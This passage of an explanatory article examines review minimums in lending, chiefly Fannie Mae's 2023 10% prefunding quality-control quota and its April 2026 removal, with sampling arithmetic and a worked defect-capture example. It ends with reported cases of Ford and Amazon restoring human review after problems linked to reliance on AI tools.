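The manager's $450,000 fine was less than a thousandth of the $613 million that U.S. Bank's parent paid, but that amount matters more to a manager than to a large bank. Whether it deters other managers depends on how likely they think such a fine is. A manager who puts the chance at one in 50 faces an expected cost of $9,000, which a bonus for meeting the budget could easily exceed. TD's managers knew about the U.S. Bank case and still let most of their own below-threshold testing lapse.

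Personal liability can also discourage people from writing things down, since written warnings helped show what LaFontaine knew. A minimum counters this if it requires written evidence before reviews are reduced. If the number of reviews drops without a signed case for it, the missing document is itself a breach, and an examiner doesn't have to prove what anybody knew.

### Fannie Mae's 10% rule

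A business partner can also enforce a minimum. Fannie Mae bundles the mortgages it buys into securities, about $3.5 trillion of which were outstanding at the end of January, according to American Banker's *GSEs ease prefunding rules, extend manufactured housing terms*. A lender that wants to sell loans to Fannie Mae must follow its rules, including those on quality checks before and after the lender pays out the money. The checks before payment, called prefunding reviews, are the only ones that can stop a bad loan from being made.

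Until September 2023, lenders decided how many prefunding reviews to do. Fannie Mae expected them to check more loans when quality was getting worse, but it wrote in *Beyond the Guide* that many had not done so in past market cycles, and gave this as its reason for changing the policy. Each month, a lender now had to check either 750 loans or 10% of the number it had closed the month before, whichever was fewer. A lender that closed 1,000 loans a month had to check 100, while one that closed 30,000 had to check 750, or 2.5%.

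The lender had to choose loans with a higher potential for errors, and Fannie Mae recommended, but did not require, a random sample as well. Some reviews had to cover the full file, but the rule did not specify how many. A lender could fill most of its quota by checking only one part of each file, such as the borrower's income. Fannie Mae recommended these partial reviews as a way to review more loans without adding staff. The 10% minimum therefore set how many loans a lender had to review but did little to control how closely it reviewed them.

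Lenders had to check 10% of the previous month's loan count, so the rule was loosest when business was growing. A lender that grew from 500 loans one month to 1,000 the next had to check only 50 of the 1,000, or 5%, while one that shrank from 1,000 to 500 had to check 100 of the 500, or 20%. In June 2025 Fannie Mae added a second way to count, described in its *Selling Guide Part D, Ensuring Quality Control* (2025). A lender could check 10% of the loans it expected to close in the current month, provided it confirmed afterwards that it had reached 10%. Since the old method remained available, the new one mainly helped lenders whose business was shrinking.

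Fannie Mae removed the fixed 10% minimum on 1 April 2026. Its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026) attributes the changes to its quality rules to "lender feedback" and describes the removal as reinstating flexibility for lenders to design samples around their own risks. Lenders could adopt the change immediately and had to do so for reviews from 1 July. They also no longer have to target error-prone loans in their prefunding reviews.

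Under Fannie Mae's *D1-2-01, Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026), a lender must still select loans every month from each of its production channels, review some files in full, and use reviewers who had no part in making the loan. Fannie Mae no longer sets a minimum for every lender, but it can impose one on a lender whose sample does not "effectively identify risk".

Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) appeared a week later and applies to lenders that use AI or machine learning to make or manage loans. It took effect on 6 August and requires clear policies for reducing AI's risks, according to Inside Mortgage Finance (2026).

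### The checks that remain after closing

The larger safeguard is still in place. Fannie Mae's *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires every lender to review a random sample of finished loans in full, and to complete each monthly cycle within 90 days. The sample must be either 10% of the lender's loans or large enough to estimate the share with defects to within two percentage points, at 95% confidence. The lender must draw separate samples from the loans it made and the loans it acquired, and must also review loans it considers especially risky.

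The statistical option can mean much less work. If 3% of a lender's loans have serious defects, the usual formula gives a sample of 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.02², or about 280 loans. Spread over six months, that is about 47 a month, compared with 100 a month under the 10% option for a lender that makes 1,000 loans a month. But the result is rough, since the true defect rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5% when the estimate is 3%.

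### Reasons for and against the removal

Lenders had fair reasons to dislike the quota. A lender whose borrowers mostly have salaries and simple finances gains less from checking every tenth loan than a lender with many self-employed borrowers does. A quota also rewards quick checks of many files over thorough reviews of a few doubtful ones. Even without a quota, lenders have a reason to check, because they may have to buy back a defective loan. The Independent Community Bankers of America, in Independent Banker's *Fannie Mae reduces lender requirements* (2026), listed the end of the quota among several reductions in what lenders must do.

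The best argument for keeping the quota is the one Fannie Mae made in 2023, that lenders had this flexibility before and many failed to check more loans when they needed to. The April announcement contains no defect figures and does not explain why lenders would behave differently now. The remaining random sample finds defects only after the lender has paid out the money, when the lender can often correct the paperwork but can't refuse the loan.

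Removing the number seems defensible because Fannie Mae kept the random sample after closing, which is the check that measures quality. The cuts to reporting are harder to defend. Lenders' prefunding reports to their managers no longer have to include the initial defect rate, the calculation behind the sample size, or trends in defects by category. Written plans for fixing problems no longer have to name root causes or the people responsible. A manager would need most of this information to judge whether the sample had become too small. Lenders must still compare their rate of the most serious defects with a target at least once a quarter.

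### Which defect data would settle it

In 2023, Fannie Mae offered a good measure of how much of a lender's quality risk its targeted checks find, called the "defect capture rate". It can be calculated by dividing the number of defective loans that reviewers fix before closing by the total number of defective loans, including those estimated from the random sample to have been missed. In an invented example, a lender closes 1,000 loans a month, of which 50 would have serious defects if nobody checked.

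| | Under the quota | After removal, with better targeting | After removal, with less protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans checked before closing | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Defective loans fixed | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Share of checked loans with defects | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Defective loans closed | 30 | 30 | 38 |
| Defect rate after closing | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Defect capture rate | 40% | 40% | 24% |

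The share of checked loans with defects rises in both of the last two columns. A lender could cite the increase from 20% to 30% as proof of better targeting when it had only stopped checking the less suspicious loans. Only the figures from after closing show which happened. Even the worse outcome might be worth accepting, because the lender has saved 60 reviews and let through eight more defective loans. It saves money overall if the average defect costs less than 7.5 times as much as a review.

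A single lender could hardly detect such a change. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the defect rate from 3% to 4%, it would need about 5,300 random reviews both before and after the change. At 100 reviews a month, each set would take more than four years. Fannie Mae could find out much sooner by pooling its lenders' results and comparing the rise in defect rates after closing between lenders that cut their prefunding reviews after April 2026 and lenders that kept checking 10%, allowing for changes in the kinds of loans they made. Because the cycle takes up to 90 days, results for loans made in July may not have arrived until the end of October. Losses from defaults will take years to appear.

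### Firms that brought people back

If firms regularly cut human review and regretted it, some should have restored it by now. Two large companies made news in 2026 for apparently doing so, but neither case is clear.

*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in June that Ford had hired about 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees, to train junior staff and rework its AI tools. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence" and adjusting design requirements would give it a high-quality product, according to *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied extensively on automated quality systems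 without getting the results it wanted. Motor1 linked the hiring to Ford's record number of recalls in 2025. In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mass-market brands in J.D. Power's study of initial quality for the first time in 16 years.

Ford's executives plainly thought they had relied on software too much. But they did not say that Ford had removed reviewers to save money, and the engineers do more than check the software's work. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an assessment of one news article. Despite the entry's title, that assessment found no sign that Ford's AI systems had malfunctioned or caused harm. Other changes that Ford made over those three years may also have contributed to the better ranking.

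Amazon disputes that it brought review back. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. It quoted a briefing about a "trend of incidents" linked to such changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such approval rule, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

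Job cuts may have contributed. Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* reproduces a Financial Times passage in which several Amazon engineers blamed the cuts for an increase in the urgent incidents their units faced each day. Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate roles in January, though the passage does not show how many of them involved reviewing code. If the newspaper is right about the approval rule, Amazon added a check within about two months of those cuts and assigned it to senior engineers. The check would do little unless Amazon also gave them time to read the changes.
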